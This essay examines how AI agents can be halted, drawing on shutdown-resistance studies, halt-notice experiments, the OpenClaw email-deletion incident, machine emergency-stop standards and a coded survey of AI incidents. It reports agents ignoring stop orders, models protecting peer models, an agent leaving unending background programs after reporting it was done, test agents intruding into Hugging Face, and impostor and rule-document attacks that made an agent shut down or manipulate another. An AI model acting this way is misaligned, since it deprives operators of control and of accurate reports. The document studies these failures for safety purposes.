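Researchers at the University of California found that models acted to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) reports that this "peer preservation" increased when a model knew that other models existed in the scenario. The goal of finishing its own task does not obviously explain why a model would protect another one. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human data, where people protect relatives and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival.

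An agent that ignores an order to halt does the same damage whether it misunderstood the order or was driven to finish its task, but the two causes need different fixes. Clearer wording should resolve a misunderstanding, while a drive to finish may require a change in training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting past obstacles to a solution. Lebedev thinks a person announcing a shutdown looks to the model like another obstacle. The evidence suggests that both causes contribute, in proportions that vary between models. An operator who doesn't know the proportions for a particular model shouldn't rely on wording alone.

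### Why 15.8 percent and 97 percent don't conflict

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Its benchmark, IMPRESS, tests whether agents do harm in realistic situations where nobody asks for anything harmful and nothing has malfunctioned. In one example, an agent is summarising patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. With another ambulance on its way, the agent decides to upload the records to an outside service because that would be faster.

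Each scenario pairs a possible motive for bad behaviour with a harmful action. The main version has 1,396 scenarios, covering five motives and five kinds of action. The researchers gave each scenario to 21 models with simulated tools and told them to act on their own. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

Agents did so in 20.9 percent of scenarios on average. The rate was highest, at 26.0 percent, when the motive was to save effort. It was among the lowest, at 15.8 percent, when the motive was to resist a shutdown or restriction. Chen and colleagues think this lower rate is probably due to developers emphasising shutdown in safety training.

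The 15.8 percent figure is the share of these scenarios in which an agent took the harmful action chosen for that scenario, such as deceiving someone or leaking data. It does not measure how many agents defeated a shutdown. An agent that leaked a file while facing replacement would count even if the leak did nothing to prevent the replacement, and an agent that blocked its replacement by some other means might not count.

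The IMPRESS average also depends on which harmful actions the scenarios test. Across all motives, agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5 percent of the scenarios that tested for it and resorted to blackmail in 0.3 percent. Adding more blackmail scenarios would therefore lower the overall rate without making any agent safer. Palisade recorded only interference with a shutdown, in one environment. Its 97 percent figure is for a single model in the condition where that model did worst, while IMPRESS averages over 21 models.

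Despite these differences, both studies found that instructions were an unreliable remedy. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of harm fell only from 20 to 17 percent on a sample of 400 scenarios. The instruction prevented harm in about 8 percent of the scenarios but introduced it in another 5 percent that had previously gone well.

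*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user applied pressure over several turns. One of its five categories includes agents that don't respond properly when someone interrupts or corrects them. Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1 percent of episodes, but that figure covers all five categories, so it isn't the rate at which agents ignored interruptions.

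### An order to halt partway through

In a more direct test, Munirathinam had an agent log in to a server to check its health. The agent had to look up the disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The software did not enforce these instructions.

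OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. After the notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. Neither model mentioned the notice when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 trials, but only after finishing the work.

An agent may be right to ignore a notice in a command's output. Attackers plant instructions in web pages and files, so an agent should be suspicious of orders that arrive this way. It has much less excuse for ignoring a message in the conversation, where an operator would normally give orders.

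Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better, stopping in 16 of 20 trials even though the notice was in the command's output. Munirathinam had also tested these models with a login notice saying that automated agents should not use the server at all, and the models ranked differently on that test.

| Model | Withdrew when told not to start | Stopped when told to halt partway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
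| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at the login and never stopped partway, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A company that checks only whether its agent refuses forbidden jobs could easily overestimate how well the agent follows orders. The samples are small, but the gap between GPT-4o-mini's two results is too large to be chance.

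A further experiment compared asking the model to stop with having the scaffold stop it. Six models worked on a simulated task, and a halt notice appeared in a tool's output. In one condition, the model decided how to respond. In the other, the scaffold ended the loop as soon as it detected the notice.

The scaffold stopped all 120 runs. As Munirathinam says, the design guaranteed this result, so it only confirms that the code worked. When the decision was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of these stops. The other five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of their 100 runs. The agents that carried on took 195 further actions in total.

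Each further action by the refund agent could be another £900 payment, so the manager's stop order should go to the scaffold. But if the scaffold halts whenever a certain phrase appears in a tool's output, anyone who can put the phrase there can also halt the agent.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was running OpenClaw on a small computer at home. OpenClaw is a freely available program that connects a language model to services such as email and messaging. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing her inbox anyway, and continued after she sent two differently worded stop orders from her phone.

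She finally ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes, but by then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Of the four places where someone can stop an agent, she had first tried the model, which failed, and then the machine running the agent, which worked.

According to Yue's account in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened conversation no longer included her instruction to wait for approval.

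The agent gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Yue's explanation is more plausible, since a model can easily produce an apology that agrees with whatever its user has just said.

Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why her later orders failed. The model may have read them and carried on, like the OpenAI models in Munirathinam's test. Or OpenClaw may have held them back until the current run ended, in which case the model had no chance to comply. These two problems would need quite different remedies, and the news reports don't show which one occurred.

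Tom's Hardware adds that readers told Yue that OpenClaw is hard-coded to halt when it receives a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the program already had an operator stop that didn't depend on the model, and she didn't trigger it because she wrote whole sentences. People who need to halt an agent in a hurry are unlikely to remember the exact word.

An agent's owner can at least go to the machine to stop it, but a third party usually can't. Perez recounts that in July 2026, Hugging Face had to block an attack by OpenAI's test agents without knowing whose they were.

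### Halting for the wrong person

An agent that halted for anyone who asked would have the opposite fault. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. These agents also ran on OpenClaw, and each had an owner, a server, an email account and access to the chat service Discord.

One of these researchers was the impostor mentioned earlier, who persuaded an agent named Ash to erase its files and hand over its privileges. The researcher had taken the Discord display name of Ash's owner, Chris. The false name didn't work in a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, because Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, didn't match the owner's.

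The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange in that channel and accepted the name without checking the number. The paper's summary of the case says that Ash complied with an order to shut down, but a caption says only that it began preparing to.

Ash could tell its owner from an impostor in one channel but not in another, because the check depended on the information available to the model in each. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's identification number in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. They add that this is harder for agents that work across several services, because each service identifies people differently.

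A false order can also reach an agent through another agent. A different researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document, then edited the document to add a special day on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash then sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. Verifying that Ash had sent the email would not have revealed that a stranger had written the rules behind it.

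Ash also had trouble stopping itself. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used this to extract bigger and bigger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it. The software gave it no way to filter messages or halt its processing. Ash immediately agreed to stay when its owner told it to.

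These cases show what can happen but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the study didn't record every unsuccessful attempt.

### Agents that keep each other going

The same researchers tried four ways of trapping agents in a loop. The idea came from an accident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages, so stopping the agent had been a mistake.

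When the researchers tried to produce a real loop, the results were mixed:

- Asked to check its files until nothing had changed, Ash waited about three minutes, found them stable and stopped.
- Asked to monitor a file that changed every time it was checked, Ash started two background programs with no condition for ending, and reported that the setup was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
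- Told to answer each other's messages with a comment and a new question, Ash and Flux kept talking for at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), roughly the length of a short novel, and did little damage. But each agent was following its instructions, and every reply gave the other a new reason to write, so neither had a point at which to stop. They also designed a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested.

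The background programs are a more serious problem for anyone trying to stop an agent, because they keep running after the agent reports that it has finished. An operator who then shuts down the model may believe that everything has stopped. Ash could explain why such programs would be wasteful and hard to shut down later, but it left them running and offered to build a version that would handle more files.

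### Do newer models know when to stop?

Operators would have less to do if agents reliably recognised when to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tested this ability on 97 multi-stage data-analysis tasks. At some points the agent should stop because an earlier requirement has failed, while at others it should continue.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in only 23 percent of the cases that called for it. The researchers then added an instruction saying that a justified stop would count as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn no credit. Astra's correct stops rose to 79 percent, but its correct continuations fell from 82 to 67 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23 percent with the instruction, and 12 of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. The prospect of losing credit therefore can't be the only reason agents carry on.

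A smaller follow-up compared different instructions on two of the agents. A stated rule about when to stop helped one agent without making it abandon valid work. The other abandoned more valid work under the rule than it had with simple permission to stop. A company would therefore need to test the wording on the model it uses.

Whether permission is worthwhile for GPT-6 Astra depends on how often it should stop. It gains 56 percentage points where stopping is right and loses 15 where continuing is right. If $g$ is the share of cases in which it should continue, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, permission improves the overall result when

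$$56(1-g) > 15g$$

or when $g$ is below about 79 percent. In the earlier refund example, paying an invalid claim cost four times as much as holding a valid one. With those costs, permission is worth giving until about 94 percent of claims are valid. Above that, the agent's needless stops would cost the shop more than its extra caution saved, unless somebody could quickly check the claims it held.

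## What does a stop that is safe to use require?

An agent that obeys every order to halt can still do damage by halting at the wrong moment. Suppose the refund agent's scaffold pays a claim and then marks it as paid. If the manager kills the program between the two steps, the claim still looks unpaid, and the agent will pay it again after a restart. Reversing the steps doesn't help, because a halt between them then leaves the claim marked as paid when the customer hasn't received the money.

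Machines have the same problem in a more dangerous form, and engineers have written standards for dealing with it.

### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action at any time, and it must override the machine's other functions. The stop must also not create new hazards. For example, some machine tools hold a steel part in place with a magnet, which may have to stay on during a stop because the part could fly off if the power were cut. The stop must not interfere with other protection either, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

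ISO also requires designers to ensure that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time for that, so the designer must consider the consequences in advance.

ISO requires a machine to ignore every start command after someone presses the stop button, until a person deliberately resets the stop. The reset itself must not start the machine. Revoking the refund agent's payment key met neither requirement, because the agent kept retrying and a new key restarted it. Under ISO's rule, the new key would only have allowed a restart, and someone would still have had to order it.

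A companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

| Stop category | What the machine does | What the refund agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | The server kills the program, even halfway through a payment |
| 1 | Comes to rest under control, then loses power | The scaffold completes or cancels the current payment, saves its records and exits |
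| 2 | Comes to rest under control and keeps its power | The scaffold sends no more requests but keeps its open cases in memory |

An emergency stop normally uses category 0 or 1, depending on the risks of the machine. The trade magazine Control Design gives the example of a cold rolling mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. If the power were cut at once, the sheet would still be under tension and could break. A category 1 stop therefore lowers the tension first. In a fire, the magazine recommends category 0, because people need to get out.

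A machine in a category 2 stop could move again at any moment. The robot maker Universal Robots therefore uses a safety system to check that the robot stays where it stopped. A paused agent needs a similar check, in which a program separate from the model confirms that no payments are going out.

### From the escalator to the agent

Perez arranges stops into four types, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI.

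The escalator is the easiest case because anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe. But in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because a prank stop can throw riders off their feet. It put up prominent signs after an escalator strangled a rider.

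A process plant, such as a refinery, is harder to stop safely because an abrupt stop can cause a disaster. The plant contains hot, pressurised or reacting material, so trained operators and automatic systems have to shut it down in a set order. They first have to recognise the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but staff thought the cause was a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

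On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the next. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the driver of the following train. After hearing a charge go off, that driver had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

Passengers have less direct control. On modern trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw little or no response, about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them. A system therefore needs to confirm that it has received an order to stop, especially if the stop takes effect slowly.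 When Summer Yue repeatedly messaged the agent deleting her email, she had little way to tell from its silence whether it had received her messages.

An agent can pose all these difficulties at once, because its parts run on several firms' servers and may have to stop in the right order. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, it may also work around the stop.

### When a halted system does harm

In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive that night, and the firefighters shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town,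 derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

The first halt was safe only while an engine ran, and the second halt switched that engine off. A safe state therefore mustn't depend on anything that somebody might reasonably turn off next. For example, a paused agent's safe state might depend on a program that renews a temporary block on payments. If an operator tidied up by closing every program with the agent's name on it, the block would lapse and any held payments would go through.

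A different problem arose in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver struck a pedestrian and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision. The taxi therefore began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her. Cruise gives the same distance in its account of an outside law firm's review.

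The engineering consultancy Exponent also examined the crash. It found that the car's software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. As a result, the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor bump, because other cars may hit one that is standing in a traffic lane. But the rule was safe only if the software had correctly identified what happened in the crash, and its information is likely to be worst during a crash. The car had already stopped, then moved again to reach a position its program treated as better. A safer rule would have kept the car still after any collision until the software could rule out a person underneath or somebody had looked.

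Staying still can cause problems too. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waiting for an answer was a cautious choice for each car, but so many asked at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars blocked streets.

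Version C of the refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent passes two doubtful claims a minute to a manager who needs three minutes for each. She receives 120 an hour and settles 20, so the backlog grows by 100 every hour. Each held claim is harmless by itself, but customers with valid claims may soon wait days. The shop would need spare staff or a rule for which claims to settle first.

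I would still give the rule for the stalled car priority over the rule for the moving car when nobody knows what is under the wheels, because injuries, unlike traffic jams, may be permanent.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe design needs a safe state that the system can reach even while something is broken. Perez notes that in many process plants, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards such a state. The railway follows the same principle when it treats silence as danger.

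Developers could give an agent's scaffold a payment key that expires every five minutes unless a separate monitoring program renews it. If the monitor crashed or someone cut its connection, payments would end within five minutes, even if nobody noticed. Perez describes similar proposals for the processors that run AI models, which would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation. The disadvantage is that a fault in the monitor also halts an agent that is working properly, which a shop can tolerate but a hospital couldn't accept for a ventilator.

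A fail-operational design keeps working through a fault because no safe state is available yet. The same system often needs both this and a safe stop. A driverless car on a motorway needs working steering and brakes until it reaches a safe place, and then it should stay there. An aircraft may need hours to reach one. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their soonest planned landing.

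A designer therefore has to know how long any system must keep working before it can safely stop. The refund agent needs about as long as it takes to finish or cancel one payment. In its safe state, no payment would be half complete, no new payment could start, and customers with urgent claims could reach a person.

### How long does a stop take?

Stop latency runs from the start of the harm, so it includes the time before anyone notices the problem. Suppose the shop has grown and its agent now pays forty refunds a minute. A fault makes 5 percent of them wrong, at a cost of £400 each, so the shop loses £800 a minute on two wrong refunds. Staff take thirty minutes to detect the problem and ten to decide on a stop, and the stop takes another two minutes to work.

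By then the scaffold has also sent the payment service 100 refunds that are still unpaid. On average, five of them are wrong. If the service pays them at the usual rate, the last one goes out two and a half minutes after the agent stops.

| Stage | Minutes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 30 | £24,000 |
| Deciding to stop | 10 | £8,000 |
| Making the stop take effect | 2 | £1,600 |
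| Paying the refunds already queued | 2.5 | £2,000 |
| Total | 44.5 | £35,600 |

Even an instant off switch would save only £1,600, less than 5 percent of the total. Cancelling the queue would save more, and halving the detection time would save £12,000.

Every minute costs £800 at any stage, so the shop should start with the minutes that are cheapest to remove. Faster detection offers the largest saving. If an employee checks two randomly chosen refunds a minute, she will take ten minutes, or twenty checks, on average to find a wrong one. She would need 59 checks, or almost half an hour, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. An automatic comparison of every refund with the price of the order would find the first overpayment in about thirty seconds on average, but it would only detect overpayments. The employee could also notice errors that nobody had thought to write an automatic check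 for.

The ten minutes of deciding may be even cheaper to remove, because a written rule costs almost nothing. The shop could tell staff to pause the agent whenever they find two wrong refunds in an hour, without asking anyone first. Knight Capital's engineers had no such guidance. The shop's rule would spare staff from having to weigh the consequences on the spot, as ISO's requirement does for a machine operator.

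These results depend on the numbers. If an agent could move the shop's entire bank balance in one transfer, a stop that took two minutes to take effect would be far too slow, and almost any delay in detecting the problem would be too long. The shop would therefore need a check before the transfer went through.

### Does the emergency button come too late?

Arnold and Scheutz make a general argument of this kind in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), a response to work on interruptible agents, including Orseau and Armstrong's. Even if an agent never resists its button, they argue, somebody has to know when to press it. Researchers had said little about how people would detect bad behaviour, or how much damage it would do before they detected it. Switching a system off may also be the wrong remedy. When Volkswagen rigged its cars to cheat in emissions tests, the useful response was to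 find and correct the cheating.

They propose testing the system continually while it runs. A separate layer of software, which they call an ethical core, would sit between the hardware and the AI system. It would generate scenarios, run the system's decision-making on them in a simulated world and compare the results with principles that the system can't change. For example, a driverless car might gradually lose its ability to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because ignoring them makes its journeys faster. A simulated junction could reveal this before the car reached a real one. The system mustn't be able to detect that it is being tested, or it might learn to behave well only in tests.

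The refund figures support their main point, because more than two-thirds of the loss comes before anyone detects the fault. But their remedy has two weaknesses. The simulation can only test situations that its designers think of or scenario generator produces, so it would probably miss the shop's currency error. The tests have also become harder to keep secret because, as Perez notes, current models often suspect when researchers are testing them.

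Arnold and Scheutz would keep the button, which they describe as one form of back-up, and their ethical core includes a minimal shutdown mechanism. ISO likewise allows a machine's emergency stop to supplement guards and other safeguards, but not to replace them.

Earlier checks also need a stop to trigger. If the shop detected the fault in one minute but could not halt the agent, it would still lose £48,000 in the next hour. Better detection makes the stop more valuable, because using it sooner prevents more of the harm.

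### A stop for the refund agent

A single button that ends everything would be too drastic for weak evidence, so people would hesitate to use it. The shop could instead have several steps:

1. Throttle the agent, for example from forty refunds a minute to four.
2. Pause it, so that it starts no new payments but keeps its open cases.
3. Withdraw its permission to pay.
4. Cancel the work it has passed on, including queued payments and any helper programs.
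5. Save a record of what it has done and what it was about to do.
6. End the program.

The order of the steps matters. If the same key both makes and cancels payments, the shop could not cancel the queued payments at step 4 after withdrawing the key at step 3, so it needs a separate key for cancelling. Ending the program before saving its records could destroy the only list of half-finished payments. In an emergency, such as an attacker controlling the agent, staff should go straight to step 3 and accept some cleanup afterwards.

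Throttling is useful because it is worth doing on very little evidence. Suppose ten minutes of throttling costs the shop £200 in delays, since staff can let the urgent claims through first, and ten minutes of pausing costs £600. If the fault is real, throttling saves £7,200 in that time and pausing saves £8,000. When the probability of a real fault is $p$, the two options are worth

$$7{,}200p - 200 \quad\text{and}\quad 8{,}000p - 600.$$

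Throttling is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above about 3 percent, but pausing is better than throttling only when $p$ is above 50 percent. An automatic alarm could therefore throttle the agent without waiting for a person. If it did so ten minutes after the fault began, the loss over the full 42 minutes would fall from £33,600 to £10,560.

### Undoing what the agent has done

At full speed, the agent pays 1,680 refunds in those 42 minutes, and about 84 are wrong. The shop has to ask those customers for the money back, and some will have spent it.

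Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the payment service held every refund for an hour, all 1,680 would still be waiting when the stop took effect, and the shop could cancel the wrong ones at no loss. But this only works if somebody notices the problem within the hour. Staff who normally find out by watching the bank balance would have to monitor the agent's refund requests instead, because the balance wouldn't change until the hold ended. Perez would use such delays only for actions harmful enough to justify them, and would make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

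The record should be kept where the agent can't change it, and it should cover what happened after the stop as well as before. Fortune reports that in early contacts with some regulators, Cruise said only that its car had stopped after hitting a woman. The company had a 45-second video that showed the car moving off again. According to Cruise, a law firm's review found that staff had played the video, or tried to, in briefings the day after the crash, but hadn't said aloud that the car had dragged her.

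### Who is pressing the button?

Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, but if an agent halts for anyone, people like the impostor who posed as Ash's owner can stop it. Perez argues that something other than the agent should authenticate a stop order, and that the agent should have no say in whether a valid order binds it. Authentication takes time, though, and the shop loses £2,400 if the manager spends three minutes looking for a password.

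The shop could require more proof of authority for steps that are harder to reverse. Any employee could throttle or pause the agent from a screen in the office, but withdrawing keys or ending the program would require the manager's credentials. Giving every employee this access would lead to some needless pauses. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The shop can at least log who paused the agent, while a railway often can't identify who set off an alarm.

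An order to resume should need stronger proof than any other order, because a false one restarts the harm. A well-meant order can also restart it, as happened with the new payment key, so the shop should display a note of who stopped the agent and why.

### Starting again

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a halted system to service. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA allowed Boeing's 787 to fly again only once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. The 737 MAX needed new software and pilot training before it could return to service. Perez points out that neither grounding order set a return date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

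The shop could set similar conditions. Someone has to find and fix the cause, and compare the agent's records with the payment service's so that the agent doesn't pay any claim twice. The agent could then restart at four refunds a minute, with an employee checking each one. If 5 percent of refunds were still wrong, the chance of 100 correct refunds in a row would be about 0.6 percent, so 25 minutes without an error would be good evidence that the repair had worked.

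This test assumes that those 100 claims are like the ones that went wrong. If the fault affects only customers in Hong Kong, and the shop restarts the agent while those customers are asleep, the agent could handle all 100 claims correctly with the fault still there. Staff should therefore include some of the claims that originally went wrong, with payments switched off, before returning the agent to full speed.

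## Who may stop a running AI system, and how often does anyone do so?

The shop's owner can decide who may pause the refund agent and on what grounds. Deciding this is much harder for a model that millions of people use, or for an agent that is active inside somebody else's computers. A government, a court, the developer and the victim may each have some claim to halt the system, but each may lack something they need to do it.

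Perez breaks the problem into four questions:

- What can people stop, at which point, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

People easily overlook that a pause can depend on who finds the fault. Suppose a customer tells the shop that she received £900 for a £90 order. She has excellent evidence of a fault, but if the shop's rule counts only errors that staff find, her report can't trigger a pause.

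### Two halts in the summer of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters that divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of approved organisations got the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

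The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round the filters, but the letter gave no details. The company objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. These objections didn't delay the halt. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method, and access returned the next day.

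In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the roughly 1,200 agents running in the test, 700 took part. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and shut the agents out of its systems without knowing where the intrusion came from. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it didn't trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

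The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, and Hugging Face used its own defences. Neither halt relied on a law about stopping AI systems.

### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. It held 1,480 incidents, of which he set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 from the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports on it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

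| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical mechanism inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents. In the rest, an institution usually did. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Built-in mechanisms, which most people would call kill switches, account for only 32 of the 241 stops.

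The models also classified incidents by whether a stop would have been feasible, and the final coding listed none as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded what was missing.

In 506 of these cases, the missing element was authority. For years, American courts used an algorithm called COMPAS to help with bail and sentencing decisions, although critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Technically, anyone could have switched it off, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. The remaining 126 cases lacked the necessary technology. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky. Stopping in time would have required hazard detection that didn't yet exist.

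These totals hide a large difference between kinds of system. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, and assistive if it helps a person to decide. His totals and percentages give the following breakdown:

| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped it | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
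| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Missing authority is mainly a problem in non-agentic systems. Among incidents involving agentic systems, authority was missing in 5 and technology in 30. Perez didn't plan this comparison in advance and presents it as exploratory.

Of the 30 incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the 5-to-30 split shouldn't be read as a finding about agents like the one in the shop. A car that can't see a trailer needs better sensors, whereas the developer of a refund agent can usually add a stop with a few lines of code. In the table's largest group of agentic incidents, 47 of the 120, a stop existed and nobody used it, as on the escalator near Boston.

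People stopped agentic systems in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for non-agentic systems. Perez doesn't claim to know why, but one possible reason is that many of the agentic systems are vehicles, which regulators already license and can therefore suspend.

Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. The company said at the time that the car was moving to a safer place to stop, so the cause may have been a poor rule for pulling over rather than resistance.

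### How much weight can the count bear?

The two models chose the same stopping mechanism in 80 percent of incidents and gave the same answer about feasibility in 60 percent. But two coders who both answer "nothing" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for the mechanism and 0.32 for feasibility, which is weak. A kappa of 0.46 with 80 percent observed agreement implies chance agreement of about 63 percent.

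Perez resolved the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand. Most of the rules for close calls work against his thesis, for example by assuming that a stop was available. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, picking hard ones, and changed the coding of five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable. Perez reports no agreement figure for it, and it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule classifies any harm from AI-generated content that spread through online platforms, such as a deepfake, as a case of missing authority, because the main thing missing was a legal duty to take the material down. But Perez also notes in the coding instructions that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so these cases could equally be classified as missing technology.

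This rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 authority cases. Leaving those cases out lowers authority's share of the gaps from 80 to 67 percent, and counting them as technology lowers it to 41 percent. Perez reclassifies only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, which lowers authority's share to 68 percent. Whether authority or technology is the more common gap therefore depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes. The result for agentic systems doesn't depend on that classification, but it rests on 35 incidents and on a label for autonomy that the models applied inconsistently.

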